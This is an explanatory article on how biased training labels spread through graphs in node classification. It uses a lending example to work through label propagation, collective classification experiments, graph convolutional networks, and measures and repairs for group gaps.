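# How Biased Labels Spread Through Graphs in Node Classification, and How to Measure It

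## Node classification, and what makes a label biased

Node classification is the task of predicting a label for each node of a graph from the nodes whose labels are known. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, where each edge joins two nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) describes a lending graph in which the nodes are clients, an edge joins clients with similar payment behaviour, and the label indicates whether a client gets a loan.

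Suppose a lender has 10,000 clients in such a graph. Loan officers have decided on applications from 400 of them, 200 women and 200 men. The other 9,600 have never applied. In one office, the officers refused many women whom they would have approved had they been men. The lender now trains a classifier on the 400 decisions and uses it to choose which of the remaining clients to offer a loan. The classifier learns from the unfair refusals, and edges connect the women this office refused to women who never applied, so its predictions for those women may be biased too. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fairness on graphs, describes credit scoring with social-network data as a practice that has produced discriminatory decisions.

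### The graph and its labels

Each client also has features, such as income, occupation and payment history. The classifier receives the decisions for 400 clients, the labelled nodes, and must predict labels for the other 9,600, the unlabelled nodes. Sex is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups being compared. Deleting sex from the features may not help much, because other features and the edges can carry the same information.

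The lender's problem is transductive, meaning that the nodes to be predicted are already in the graph during training. The classifier can use their features and edges, but not their labels. In the inductive setting, it must handle nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training. *Training-free Graph Neural Networks and the Power of Labels as Features* (2024) illustrates the difference with spam: labelling some Facebook accounts and classifying the rest is transductive, while applying the same model to X is inductive. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, warns that a model can do well transductively by memorising positions in the graph and then fail on new nodes. Evaluators should therefore know which setting a result comes from, since in the transductive setting only a test client's label is hidden during training.

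A client's recorded label is the one in the lender's files. The reference label is a less biased label for the same client, used as the standard for scoring. If a panel of underwriters re-examined all 400 files with names and sex blacked out, its verdicts could serve as reference labels, although the panel can also err and income figures may themselves reflect discrimination. Theoretical work usually makes a stronger assumption. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), for example, assumes that there is an unbiased labelling function that nobody observes, and treats the data as the output of a biased one.

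### Label bias, random noise and selection bias

Recorded labels can be wrong without being biased. What matters is how the errors fall across groups, which this error rate captures:

P(recorded label ≠ reference label | reference label = y, group = g)

Labels are biased when, for at least one value of y, the rate differs between groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) uses the same quantity with the true label in place of the reference label. If the rate is the same for every group at each value of y, the errors are random label noise in the sense used here. Such noise may still depend on y. For example, cautious officers might refuse good applicants more often than they approve bad ones, but make each error equally often for women and men. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares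 and colleagues, 2023) treats this case as a separate category, between purely random and group-dependent noise.

Suppose the panel would approve 100 of the 200 women and 100 of the 200 men. With random noise at a rate of 10%, the files would look like this:

| Group and reference label | People | Recorded "approve" | Recorded "refuse" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, approve | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
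| Women, refuse | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Men, approve | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Men, refuse | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

With label bias against women, they might look like this instead:

| Group and reference label | People | Recorded "approve" | Recorded "refuse" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, approve | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Women, refuse | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Men, approve | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
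| Men, refuse | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Both files contain 40 wrong labels, so an audit could not distinguish them by counting errors alone. The recorded approval rate is 50% for both men and women in the first file, but 50% for men and 30% for women in the second.

Random noise tends to shrink an existing gap. If the panel would approve 60% of men and 40% of women, 10% noise changes those shares to 58% and 42% on average, and the gap falls from 20 points to 16. In a small file, chance also changes the gap. With 200 people per group and a 10% error rate, the standard deviation is about three points. Label bias need not create a gap in approval rates, so comparing those rates is not a sufficient test for it. If the officers had wrongly refused 20 women and wrongly approved 20 others, the women's recorded approval rate would be back at 50%, but the officers would still have denied loans to one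 in five creditworthy women and to no creditworthy men. Wang and colleagues planted two-sided errors like these in Adult, a standard census dataset, by flipping women's labels with a probability of 30% and leaving men's labels unchanged.

Selection bias is a different fault, in which the labelled nodes are not a representative sample of the graph. It can occur even when every label is correct. Suppose the lender has files for all 100 women whom the panel would refuse but for only 43 of the 100 whom it would approve. The recorded approval rate for women is then 43 out of 143, or 30%, the same as under label bias.

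Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, give real examples of label bias and selection bias. A widely used US health-care algorithm used health costs as a proxy for health needs. Because less money had historically been spent on Black patients with the same needs, the labels understated how ill they were, which is label bias. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the data behind a fraud-risk system relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people who had done the same thing, fraud by foreigners was over-represented, which is selection bias. Favier and colleagues present this second diagnosis only as plausible.

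They also work out how the two faults distort the data, assuming that each depends only on the correct label and the group. Label bias changes a person's apparent chance of approval linearly, while selection bias multiplies the odds by a constant for each group. The difference is largest for strong applicants. For women whose features give them a 99% chance of approval by the panel, the approval rate in the files is about 59% under the label bias in the second table and about 98% with the missing files.

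Correcting labels can undo label bias but not selection bias, which leaves no wrong labels to correct. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) finds that only label bias can be recast as label noise. The two biases often occur together. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university that sees grades only for the students it admits, and whose grades may also be biased. A lender that used repayment as its label would be in the same position, since it observes repayment only on the loans it grants.

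### When only some labels are biased

The lender's labels are partially biased, meaning that the unfairness affects only some of them. Suppose half of the 100 creditworthy women applied at the unfair office, which refused 40 of those 50, while the other offices refused none. The error rate for creditworthy women is then 80% at that office and zero at the others, and the 40% in the table is the average over all 100 women. The bias could also be limited to a period, such as two years when a harsh rule was in force, or to a single annotator.

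Favier and colleagues formalise the idea with a hidden variable for each person that marks whether bias has changed that person's label. In their model, this variable depends only on the correct label and the group. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it does not fit the unfair office, where a woman's risk of a biased label also depends on where she applied. The office matters more on a graph than in a plain table because its clients may resemble one another and share edges. As a result, 40 wrong labels from one office can be close together in the graph, while 40 spread over all offices would not be, even though the group error rate is the same. Anyone planning an evaluation should therefore record where the biased labels came from as well as how many there are.

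### Two kinds of homophily

People form ties through similarity, proximity and shared interests, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, so neighbours in a graph tend to be alike. This tendency is homophily. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, measure two versions of it:

label homophily = edges that join nodes with the same label ÷ all edges

sensitive homophily = edges that join nodes of the same group ÷ all edges

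The two can be far apart. Number ten clients from 1 to 10, and let 1 to 5 be women and 6 to 10 men. The odd-numbered clients are creditworthy and the even-numbered ones are not. Twelve edges join them:

| Edges | Number | Same sex? | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5, 6–10 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 6–7, 7–8, 8–9, 9–10 | 8 | yes | no |
| 3–7, 4–8 | 2 | no | yes |

Sensitive homophily is 10/12, or 0.83, and label homophily is 4/12, or 0.33, so a client's neighbours here are a good guide to the client's sex but a poor guide to creditworthiness.

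Biased labels also distort label homophily when it is computed from recorded labels. If the office wrongly refuses client 3, her recorded label matches those of clients 2 and 4 and no longer matches that of client 7. Label homophily then rises to 5/12, although no edge has changed.

Label homophily and sensitive homophily also differ in real graphs. In two samples of Pokec, a Slovak social network, Jiang and colleagues found label homophily of 73% and 71% for users' field of work, and sensitive homophily of 95% for region in both samples. In a graph of about 400 NBA players with edges from Twitter, the figures were 39% for high or low salary and 72% for US or overseas nationality. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses a credit graph of 1,000 people that is closer to the lender's case, with label homophily of 59% for good or bad credit and sensitive homophily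 of 81% for gender.

These figures should be interpreted relative to group sizes, because sensitive homophily can be high even when edges form at random. It would be about 0.82 if 90% of nodes belonged to one group, compared with 0.5 for two equal groups.

### Measuring the gap between groups

Two measures recur in the literature. With men as the favoured group, they are:

statistical parity gap = P(predicted approve | man) − P(predicted approve | woman)

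equal opportunity gap = P(predicted approve | man, reference approve) − P(predicted approve | woman, reference approve)

The lender can compute the statistical parity gap on all 9,600 unlabelled clients from the predictions and their sex alone. To compute the equal opportunity gap, it also needs labels showing who deserved approval, and if those labels come from biased records, the measured gap will be biased too.

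Neither gap is enough to judge a classifier, since one that approves everybody scores zero on both. In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that graph models built for fairness scored well on both measures while producing extremely high false positive rates. A non-zero statistical parity gap also does not prove that the labels are biased, since the reference labels may differ between groups too.

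### Transfer and amplification

To isolate the effect of biased labels, an evaluator can train the same model twice, once on the recorded labels and once on the reference labels, and compare the gaps on the unlabelled nodes:

transferred gap = gap after training on recorded labels − gap after training on reference labels

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues made this kind of comparison on tabular data. They trained models on clean labels and on deliberately corrupted ones, then scored both sets of models against the clean labels. Subtracting one gap from the other works only if the gaps keep their signs, but Jiang and colleagues, like many others, report absolute values. If a model's gap moved from 5 points in favour of women to 5 points in favour of men, the absolute values would show no change, even though the gap had shifted by 10 points.

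Amplification occurs when the transferred gap is larger than the gap that label bias added to the labelled nodes. In the lender's files, label bias added 20 points, since the two groups' rates are 50% and 30% in the recorded labels but equal in the reference labels. Suppose the model trained on reference labels has a statistical parity gap of 4 points on the unlabelled clients. If training on recorded labels gives a gap of 16 points, the transferred gap is 16 − 4 = 12 points, so the bias has spread to clients whom no officer judged but is smaller than in the labels. If it gives a gap of 30 points, the transferred gap is 26 points, and the model has amplified the bias.

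Both sides of the comparison must use the same measure. The officers' 40 wrong refusals produce a statistical parity gap of 20 points but an equal opportunity gap of 40, because the officers approved every creditworthy man and only 60% of creditworthy women. Comparing an equal opportunity gap of 26 points with a statistical parity gap of 20 would seem to show amplification, but the two gaps aren't comparable.

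Much of the literature uses "amplify" for kinds of bias other than label bias. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) write in *FairProp* that message passing (the step in which a graph neural network combines information from neighbouring nodes) can amplify topological bias, which comes from the pattern of edges. Jiang and colleagues likewise compare how strongly node features reveal the sensitive attribute before and after that step. That comparison does not use labels, so a result of this kind would hold on a graph whose labels were all correct, and it cannot by itself show that a model amplifies label bias.

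## How label propagation carries a biased label to other nodes

Label propagation predicts a node's label by repeatedly averaging the scores of its neighbours. In its basic form it uses no features and trains no parameters, so a biased label can affect other nodes only through the graph's edges. This lets us calculate exactly how much bias reaches each node.

### The algorithm

Every node gets a score between 0 and 1. For the lender, 1 means approve and 0 means refuse. A labelled node's score is its recorded label, and an unlabelled node can start with any guess. The procedure that Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, sets out then has three steps:

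1. Replace each node's score with the average of its neighbours' scores, giving more weight to neighbours with heavier edges if the edges have weights.
2. Reset the labelled nodes to their recorded labels.
3. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

Suppose five clients form a path, A–B–C–D–E. The lender has approved A and refused E, and no officer has looked at the files of B, C and D. Their final scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, because each is the average of the scores on either side of it. Now suppose the unfair office refused A, a creditworthy woman. Her recorded label is then 0 instead of 1. Both ends of the path are now 0, so this one biased label lowers the scores of B, C and D to 0.

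Because of step 2, a wrong label never gets corrected, however strongly the neighbours contradict it. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, acknowledge that holding the labels constant makes sense only if they are free of noise. If the labels may be noisy, they suggest moving each recorded label to an extra node attached to the client. The client's score then becomes a mixture of the recorded label and the neighbours' scores. This should help with scattered random errors, because most neighbours of a wrongly labelled client then have correct labels. It should help less with the unfair office, whose wrongly refused clients may well be one another's neighbours.

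### Scores as random walks

As Zhu and colleagues explain, an unlabelled client's final score is also the probability that a random walk starting there ends at a client with label 1. The walk moves from neighbour to neighbour, taking heavier edges more often, and stops at the first labelled client it reaches. On the path, a walk from B reaches A before E three times out of four, so B's score is 0.75.

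*Random walks and electric networks* (Doyle and Snell, 2000) introduces the same calculation with a man who wanders along five blocks of Madison Avenue, with a bar at corner 0 and his home at corner 5. From corner x, he gets home before reaching the bar with probability x/5. With four blocks, the probability is x/4, which gives the scores on the path. *Classification in Networked Data* (Macskassy and Provost, 2007) applies the idea to telephone fraud, where an account's score is the probability that a walk through the call graph reaches a known fraudulent account before a known legitimate one.

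Written as a formula, the score of unlabelled client i is

score of i = sum over labelled clients j of q(i, j) × recorded label of j

where q(i, j) is the probability that a walk from i meets j before any other labelled client. These probabilities depend on the edges and on which clients have labels, but not on what the labels are. Flipping one label from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the score of i by exactly q(i, j). If the office wrongly refused 40 women, a client's score drops by the probability that a walk from that client ends at one of the 40. The same rule applies to men, so a man who shares many edges with the refused women loses score too.

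The probabilities q(i, j) add up to 1 for each client, so each score is a weighted average of recorded labels and must lie between the lowest and highest of them. *The Cover Time of Random Walks on Graphs* (2012) states this for networks of any shape.

### Why the starting guesses do not matter

The starting guesses could come from anywhere, including a classifier that is itself biased or one that someone has carefully made fair. Under label propagation they have no effect on the final scores. Here is the path with A at 1 and E at 0, first with all three guesses at 0 and then with all three at 1:

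| Round | B, C, D starting at 0 | B, C, D starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.63, 0.38, 0.13 | 0.88, 0.63, 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.73, 0.48, 0.23 | 0.77, 0.52, 0.27 |
| Limit | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 |

After n rounds, the combined weight of the starting guesses in a node's score is the probability that a walk of n steps from that node has not yet met a labelled node. On the path, that probability halves every two rounds. Zhu's proof is for a graph in which every pair of nodes shares an edge, so the influence of the guesses shrinks every round. In a sparser graph, it may take several rounds to start shrinking, but it still goes to zero if each connected part of the graph contains a labelled node. If the lender has a cluster of clients with no path to any applicant, the scores in that cluster depend entirely on the guesses.

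Only one set of final scores is possible. If there were two, the difference between them would be 0 at every labelled node and, at every unlabelled node, the average of the differences at its neighbours. Doyle and Snell show that such a quantity takes its largest and smallest values at the labelled nodes. Those values are both 0, so the difference is 0 everywhere and the two sets are identical.

Correcting the initial predictions does nothing to repair a biased system if the recorded labels stay the same.

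### How much of a group gap gets through

Individual scores depend on the details of the graph, but a simple model shows what drives the gap between groups. Suppose there are as many women as men, and every client has a typical neighbourhood. A share l of each unlabelled client's neighbours have labels, and a share h belong to the client's own group, among labelled and unlabelled neighbours alike. Let m and w be the recorded approval rates of labelled men and women, so the recorded gap is g = m − w. Let M and W be the average scores of unlabelled men and women. Averaging over neighbours gives

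M = l[hm + (1−h)w] + (1−l)[hM + (1−h)W]

W = l[hw + (1−h)m] + (1−l)[hW + (1−h)M]

The first bracket in each line is the contribution of labelled neighbours and the second is that of unlabelled ones. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

M − W = l(2h−1)g + (1−l)(2h−1)(M − W)

and solving for the score gap gives

score gap = l(2h−1)g / [1 − (1−l)(2h−1)]

With l = 0.2, h = 0.8 and g = 0.2, the result is 0.024/0.52, or about 0.046. A recorded gap of 20 points has become a score gap of 4.6 points. Other values of l and h give the following score gaps, again for a recorded gap of 20 points:

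| Own-group share of neighbours (h) | 4% of neighbours labelled | 20% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 12.9 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The 4% column matches the lender, which has labels for 400 of its 10,000 clients. When labels are scarce, a walk takes many steps before it reaches one, and it may cross to the other group at each step. It is therefore nearly as likely to stop at a man as at a woman. The whole gap remains only if no edges join the groups.

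Averaging alone cannot amplify the bias in this model, because the score gap is never larger than the recorded gap. If h is below 0.5, so that people mostly have neighbours from the other group, the gap changes sign but still shrinks.

Adding the two equations gives M + W = m + w, so the bias does not disappear when the gap narrows. In the lender's files, label bias cut women's recorded approval rate from 50% to 30% and left men's at 50%. With l = 0.2 and h = 0.8, the average score falls from 0.5 to about 0.377 for women and about 0.423 for men. An evaluator who looks only at the gap would miss that unfair refusals of women also lowered men's average score by nearly 0.08.

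### What the cut-off does

Lenders usually turn scores into decisions by approving everyone above 0.5. Suppose the recorded approval rates are 60% for men and 40% for women, while the reference labels would give 60% for both. With the same l and h, the scores are about 0.523 for men and 0.477 for women, so the rule approves every man and refuses every woman. Training on the reference labels would give everyone a score of 0.6, and the rule would approve them all. The transferred gap is therefore 100 percentage points, five times the 20-point gap that label bias put into the labelled nodes. All of the amplification comes from the cut-off, since the scores themselves differ by less than 0.05.

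The same cut-off can also hide the bias. With recorded rates of 50% and 30%, both groups' scores are below 0.5, so the lender refuses everyone and the statistical parity gap is zero. If the lender instead approves the 40% of clients with the highest scores, four in five men get a loan and no women do.

Zhu and colleagues warn that the 0.5 rule tends to produce "severely unbalanced classification" on real data. In one experiment, they used it to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, with 1,100 images of each. The scores were mostly close to 1, so the rule classified most images as 1s. The ranking of the scores was still useful, so they rescaled the two classes to match the proportions expected from the labelled data, a method called class mass normalisation. This improved accuracy on the digits considerably. The method would not help the lender in the two-group model, because the average score there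 already equals the recorded approval rate, so rescaling would leave the cut-off at 0.5. The target proportions would also come from the biased labels.

Real neighbourhoods soften the effect of the cut-off, because members of a group do not all have the same score. Some women have mostly approved neighbours and some men have mostly refused ones. Suppose the group averages are still 0.523 and 0.477, but each client's score averages a limited number of independent labels and so varies by chance. A normal approximation then gives these gaps in approvals:

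| Labels averaged in each score | Standard deviation of scores | Gap after the 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 12 points |
| 30 | 0.09 | 20 points |
| 100 | 0.05 | 36 points |

In this example, the cut-off amplifies the recorded 20-point gap only if a typical score averages more than about 30 labels, which is most likely in a dense graph with many labelled nodes. Label homophily makes amplification less likely. If creditworthy clients mostly have creditworthy neighbours, scores move towards 0 or 1, so fewer people are close enough to the cut-off for a small shift to change their result.

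The two-group model also leaves out the position of the labelled nodes. In a real graph, many walks may end at a few well-connected clients. If those clients happen to be women who were wrongly refused, averaging itself can produce a larger gap than the one in the labels. Studies of seed placement therefore vary which nodes have labels.

### An experiment on collective classification

In *Fair Collective Classification in Networked Data*, Bhaila, Wu and Wu (2022) tested collective classification, a close relative of label propagation, on two graphs. Collective classification predicts the labels of linked nodes together, so that each prediction can influence the others. Macskassy and Provost divide it into three parts: a local classifier that makes initial predictions from features, a relational classifier that predicts a node's label from its neighbours, and a procedure for updating all the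 predictions together.

Bhaila and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, as the local classifier. They combined it with two relational classifiers:

- **Weighted vote** takes the average of the neighbours' probabilities. Macskassy and Provost describe it as essentially identical to the method of Zhu and colleagues, and found that the two perform almost equally well.
- **Relational Bayes** learns from the labelled nodes how often approved and refused clients have approved neighbours. It then multiplies the evidence from all the neighbours together, along with the overall approval rate.

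Multiplying produces much more extreme scores than averaging. Suppose 60% of an approved client's neighbours are approved, compared with 40% of a refused client's, and half of all clients are approved. A client with 24 approved and 18 refused neighbours gets 0.57 from the weighted vote, which averages, and 0.92 from relational Bayes, which multiplies. In the next round, that 0.92 counts almost as much as a recorded approval.

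Bhaila and colleagues updated the estimates with relaxation labelling, running it for at most 100 rounds. Each round recalculates all unlabelled nodes at once from the previous round's estimates. Macskassy and Provost had found that this sometimes oscillates between two or more states, so each round gives slightly less weight to the neighbours than the one before, and more to the node's current estimate.

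The two graphs, German and Student, are built from tabular data. German links 955 clients of a German bank, labelled as good or bad customers, with 19,980 edges. Student links 577 pupils at two Portuguese schools, labelled by whether they passed or failed Portuguese, with 8,411 edges. The sensitive attribute is gender in German and sex in Student. Both graphs are strongly homophilous. On a scale where 0 means edges form regardless of a characteristic and 1 means they join only nodes that share it, German scores 0.67 for the label and 0.60 for gender, and Student scores 0.65 for the label and 0.57 for sex.

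The labelled nodes made up 30% of each graph. Bhaila and colleagues chose them either at random, averaging the results of five runs, or by taking the nodes with the most edges, in a single run. The table shows the statistical parity gap in absolute value, with accuracy in brackets:

| Graph and choice of labelled nodes | Features only | Weighted vote | Relational Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, random | 0.19 (67%) | 0.10 (87%) | 0.19 (91%) |
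| German, most edges | 0.17 (63%) | 0.07 (85%) | 0.12 (75%) |
| Student, random | 0.14 (72%) | 0.14 (92%) | 0.14 (86%) |
| Student, most edges | 0.12 (74%) | 0.11 (91%) | 0.23 (85%) |

Bhaila and colleagues found mixed effects from using the edges. Compared with the features-only model, using them reduced the gap in four of the eight cases, though in one of them by a single point, left it unchanged in three, and increased it in one. The increase, from 0.12 to 0.23, comes from a single run on 577 pupils. On German with random sampling, the weighted vote cut the gap from 0.19 to 0.10. They had reason to expect amplification because they cite a theory by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Filiz Garip, in which small initial advantages grow in homophilous networks where people imitate their peers.

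The one increase may come from how relational Bayes learns from the labelled nodes. When Bhaila and colleagues chose the nodes with the most edges as the labelled set, the gap in those labels was 0.089 on Student and 0.011 on German. They suggest that relational Bayes is more sensitive to such differences because it estimates both the approval rate and the typical neighbourhood from the labelled nodes. This is plausible, but the gap in the labels cannot be the whole explanation, because predictions can be far more unequal than the labels even without edges. On German, the features-only model had a gap of 0.17 in its predictions after training on labels with a gap of 0.011.

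They also varied the share of labelled nodes in Student from 10% to 40%. When the best-connected nodes were labelled, the gap was generally small at 10% and then rose rapidly, but it hardly changed when the labelled nodes were sampled at random. The two-group model predicts that the score gap grows with the labelled share, so it fits only the result for the best-connected nodes.

Two features of the design prevent the experiment from showing how far label bias spreads. The first is how Bhaila and colleagues built the edges. They connected the most similar pairs of people, and they gave the class label extra weight in the similarity measure to make the graphs homophilous. An unlabelled node's edges therefore contain information about the label the classifier is supposed to predict. A lender could not build such a graph, because it does not know the labels of the 9,600 clients who have never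 applied. The label information in the edges probably explains part of the large gain in accuracy over the features-only model. It also affects the gap, because a classifier that recovers 92% of the recorded labels will reproduce much of whatever gap those labels contain, even if no bias spreads between nodes.

Without reference labels, the transferred gap is unknown. A comparison with a features-only model cannot replace reference labels, since that model learned from the same recorded labels.

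### Repairing the predictions

Bhaila and colleagues also tried five ways to reduce the gap, with a target of 0.05. In each cell below, the first figure is for randomly chosen labelled nodes and the second is for those with the most edges:

| Repair | German, weighted vote | German, relational Bayes | Student, weighted vote | Student, relational Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.23 |
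| Fair local classifier | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.23 |
| Reweighting | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Group thresholds | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Label flipping | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| Reject option | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.23 |

The fair local classifier is a version of naive Bayes trained under a fairness constraint. On the German dataset with random sampling, its gap on its own was only 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary version. Yet using it for the initial predictions changed neither the accuracy nor the gap of the weighted vote, as expected from the argument about starting guesses. That argument does not apply to relational Bayes, which multiplies instead of averaging, and its gap did change somewhat with random sampling. A fair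 classifier would have a lasting influence on the weighted vote only if its predictions entered every round. Zhu and colleagues describe a way to do this by attaching each prediction to its client as a permanent extra neighbour, but Bhaila and colleagues did not test it.

**Reweighting** changes how much each neighbour counts. The weight for a given label in a given group is

weight = share of all nodes with that label ÷ share of the group with that label

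In the lender's files, 30% of women, 50% of men and 40% of all applicants are approved. Approved women get a weight of 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, and approved men get 0.8. Refused women get 0.86 and refused men 1.2. If a woman has eight female and two male neighbours, a man has eight male and two female neighbours, and every neighbour has their group's average score, her unweighted score is 0.34 and his is 0.46. With the neighbours' weights, both scores are 0.40. The method also applies the weight of the person's own group, which raises women's scores further and lowers men's, and it updates the weights in every round using the latest predictions.

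Reweighting met the target in all eight cases. It raised accuracy in three of the four German cases and lowered it in all four Student cases, by nearly six points at worst. But accuracy here measures agreement with the recorded labels, so approving a woman whom an officer had wrongly refused would count as an error.

**Group thresholds** do not change the averaging but give each group its own cut-off. Both cut-offs start at 0.5, and in each round the favoured group's rises while the other group's falls. The shift is set to the amount that would make the average distance between score and cut-off equal in the two groups. In the two-group model with scores of 0.523 and 0.477, the cut-offs would move to those values and the gap would close. But when scores vary within groups, equal average distances do not guarantee equal approval rates, and the method met the target in only two of the eight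 cases. On German with random sampling, it also reduced the accuracy of relational Bayes from 91% to 64%.

Label flipping and the reject option change the predictions only after the last round. Label flipping reverses the decisions for equal numbers of the lowest-scoring approved members of the favoured group and the highest-scoring refused members of the other group, until the approval rates match. It met the target in every case, as expected, because it adjusts the unlabelled nodes' predictions directly.

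The reject option also reverses uncertain predictions, approving members of the disadvantaged group and refusing members of the favoured one when their scores fall within a range around 0.5 chosen using the labelled nodes. This worked reasonably well with random sampling but poorly when the labelled nodes were those with the most edges. In the Student graph with relational Bayes, Bhaila and colleagues measured a gap of 0.01 on the labelled nodes after the repair and 0.23 on the unlabelled ones, so checking only the labelled nodes would have missed the failure. They attribute it to the labelled nodes' larger and more varied neighbourhoods, which made the chosen range unsuitable for the other nodes.

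## How graph neural networks learn and spread label bias

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies each node from its own features and those of nearby nodes, using weights it learns from the labelled nodes. Biased labels can affect its predictions for unlabelled clients in three ways. The network can learn weights that reproduce the officers' unfair rule. Message passing can make a client's sex easier to infer, which helps the network apply such a rule. Some training methods also use the network's own predictions as labels, so its mistakes become training data.

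### One layer and the training loss

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed the graph convolutional network (GCN), which many later models build on. Each client has a representation, a list of numbers that starts out as the client's features. One layer updates the representation of client i as follows:

1. Add up the representations of client i and all its neighbours, after dividing that of each client j by √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)), where d_i and d_j are the numbers of neighbours.
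2. Multiply the result by W, a matrix of weights that is the same for every client.
3. Set any negative numbers to zero.

In matrix form this is

H′ = ReLU(ÂHW)

where the rows of H are the current representations, Â contains the divisors from step 1, and ReLU is step 3. If all clients have the same number of neighbours, step 1 is a plain average over the client and its neighbours. Kipf and Welling use two layers, so a prediction draws on features up to two edges away. The last layer replaces step 3 with a softmax, which turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. For the lender, the one that matters is p_i, the predicted probability that client i should get a loan.

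Recorded labels are not among the inputs. They influence the network only through the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, which covers labelled nodes alone. With two classes it is

loss = − sum over labelled clients i of [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

where y_i is 1 if the recorded label is "approve" and 0 if it is "refuse". Suppose the network gives a creditworthy woman a probability of 0.9. If an officer approved her, she adds 0.11 to the loss. If an officer wrongly refused her, she adds 2.30, and training adjusts the weights to lower her probability.

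Because all clients share the weights, that adjustment changes other clients' probabilities too. The effect is easy to calculate for a simplified network with one layer and no step 3, which amounts to logistic regression on averaged features. Let x̄_i be the average of the features of client i and its neighbours. In one step of gradient descent, changing the recorded label of client i from 1 to 0 changes the log-odds of approval for client k by

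− learning rate × (x̄_i · x̄_k)

The dot product x̄_i · x̄_k measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction. Clients who share many neighbours have similar averages, so the damage will often be greatest close to the biased label. But in a GCN, unlike in label propagation, biased labels can also affect a cluster of clients with no path to any applicant, because the GCN applies the same weights to every client.

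### Learning the officers' rule

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which ignores the edges, can learn the unfair rule just as well. The loss is smallest when each predicted probability equals the recorded approval rate among clients with the same inputs. In the lender's files, officers approved all 100 creditworthy men and 60 of the 100 creditworthy women. If the inputs reveal both creditworthiness and sex, a model that fits the files well will predict an approval probability of 1.0 for creditworthy men and 0.6 for creditworthy women, including women who never applied.

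If the inputs also reveal which office is nearest, the model can score women near each office differently. The unfair office refused 40 of its 50 creditworthy women, so creditworthy women near it will get 0.2, and those near other offices will get 1.0. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the model with office information refuses anyone who is creditworthy.

Now suppose the inputs reveal creditworthiness but nothing about sex or office. Officers approved 160 of the 200 creditworthy applicants, so every creditworthy client gets a score of 0.8. The gap between men and women disappears, but the unfair refusals of women now lower men's scores too.

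Most real inputs are somewhere in between. Suppose they let the model guess a client's sex correctly with probability a. Among creditworthy clients who look female to the model, the recorded approval rate is 1 − 0.4a, and among those who look male it is 0.6 + 0.4a. Averaging over the actual women and the actual men gives

score gap among creditworthy clients = 0.4 × (2a − 1)²

A model that guesses sex correctly 60% of the time passes on 1.6 of the 40 points of bias. At 75% accuracy it passes on 10 points, and at 90% about 26.

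The length of training also affects how much label error a network learns. *Unified Robust Training for Graph Neural Networks against Label Noise* (2021) warns that GCNs eventually fit wrong labels completely and then generalise poorly. Kipf and Welling stop training when the loss on a separate validation set has not fallen for ten rounds. Stopping early helps against random errors, because memorising them does not improve predictions on other nodes. It does not protect against the officers' rule if the same officers labelled the validation set, because learning the rule then lowers the validation loss.

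### How averaging reveals a client's group

Message passing can raise a, the probability of guessing a client's sex correctly. Suppose men in the lender's graph work slightly longer hours than women on average. The separation between the groups is the difference between their mean hours divided by the standard deviation within each group. Now replace each client's hours with the average over d neighbours, of whom a share h belong to the client's own group.

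Averaging has two opposite effects. Each client's average now includes some people from the other group, so the difference between the means shrinks by a factor of 2h − 1. But individual variation also cancels out, so the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √d. Together:

new separation = (2h − 1) × √d × old separation

With h = 0.8 and d = 10, the factor is 0.6 × 3.16, or about 1.9. If hours originally separated men and women by half a standard deviation, averaging raises the accuracy of the best guess at a client's sex from 60% to 68%. By the formula for the score gap, the bias that a model passes on by using this guess rises from 1.6 points to 5.3, provided the model still has access to each client's own creditworthiness.

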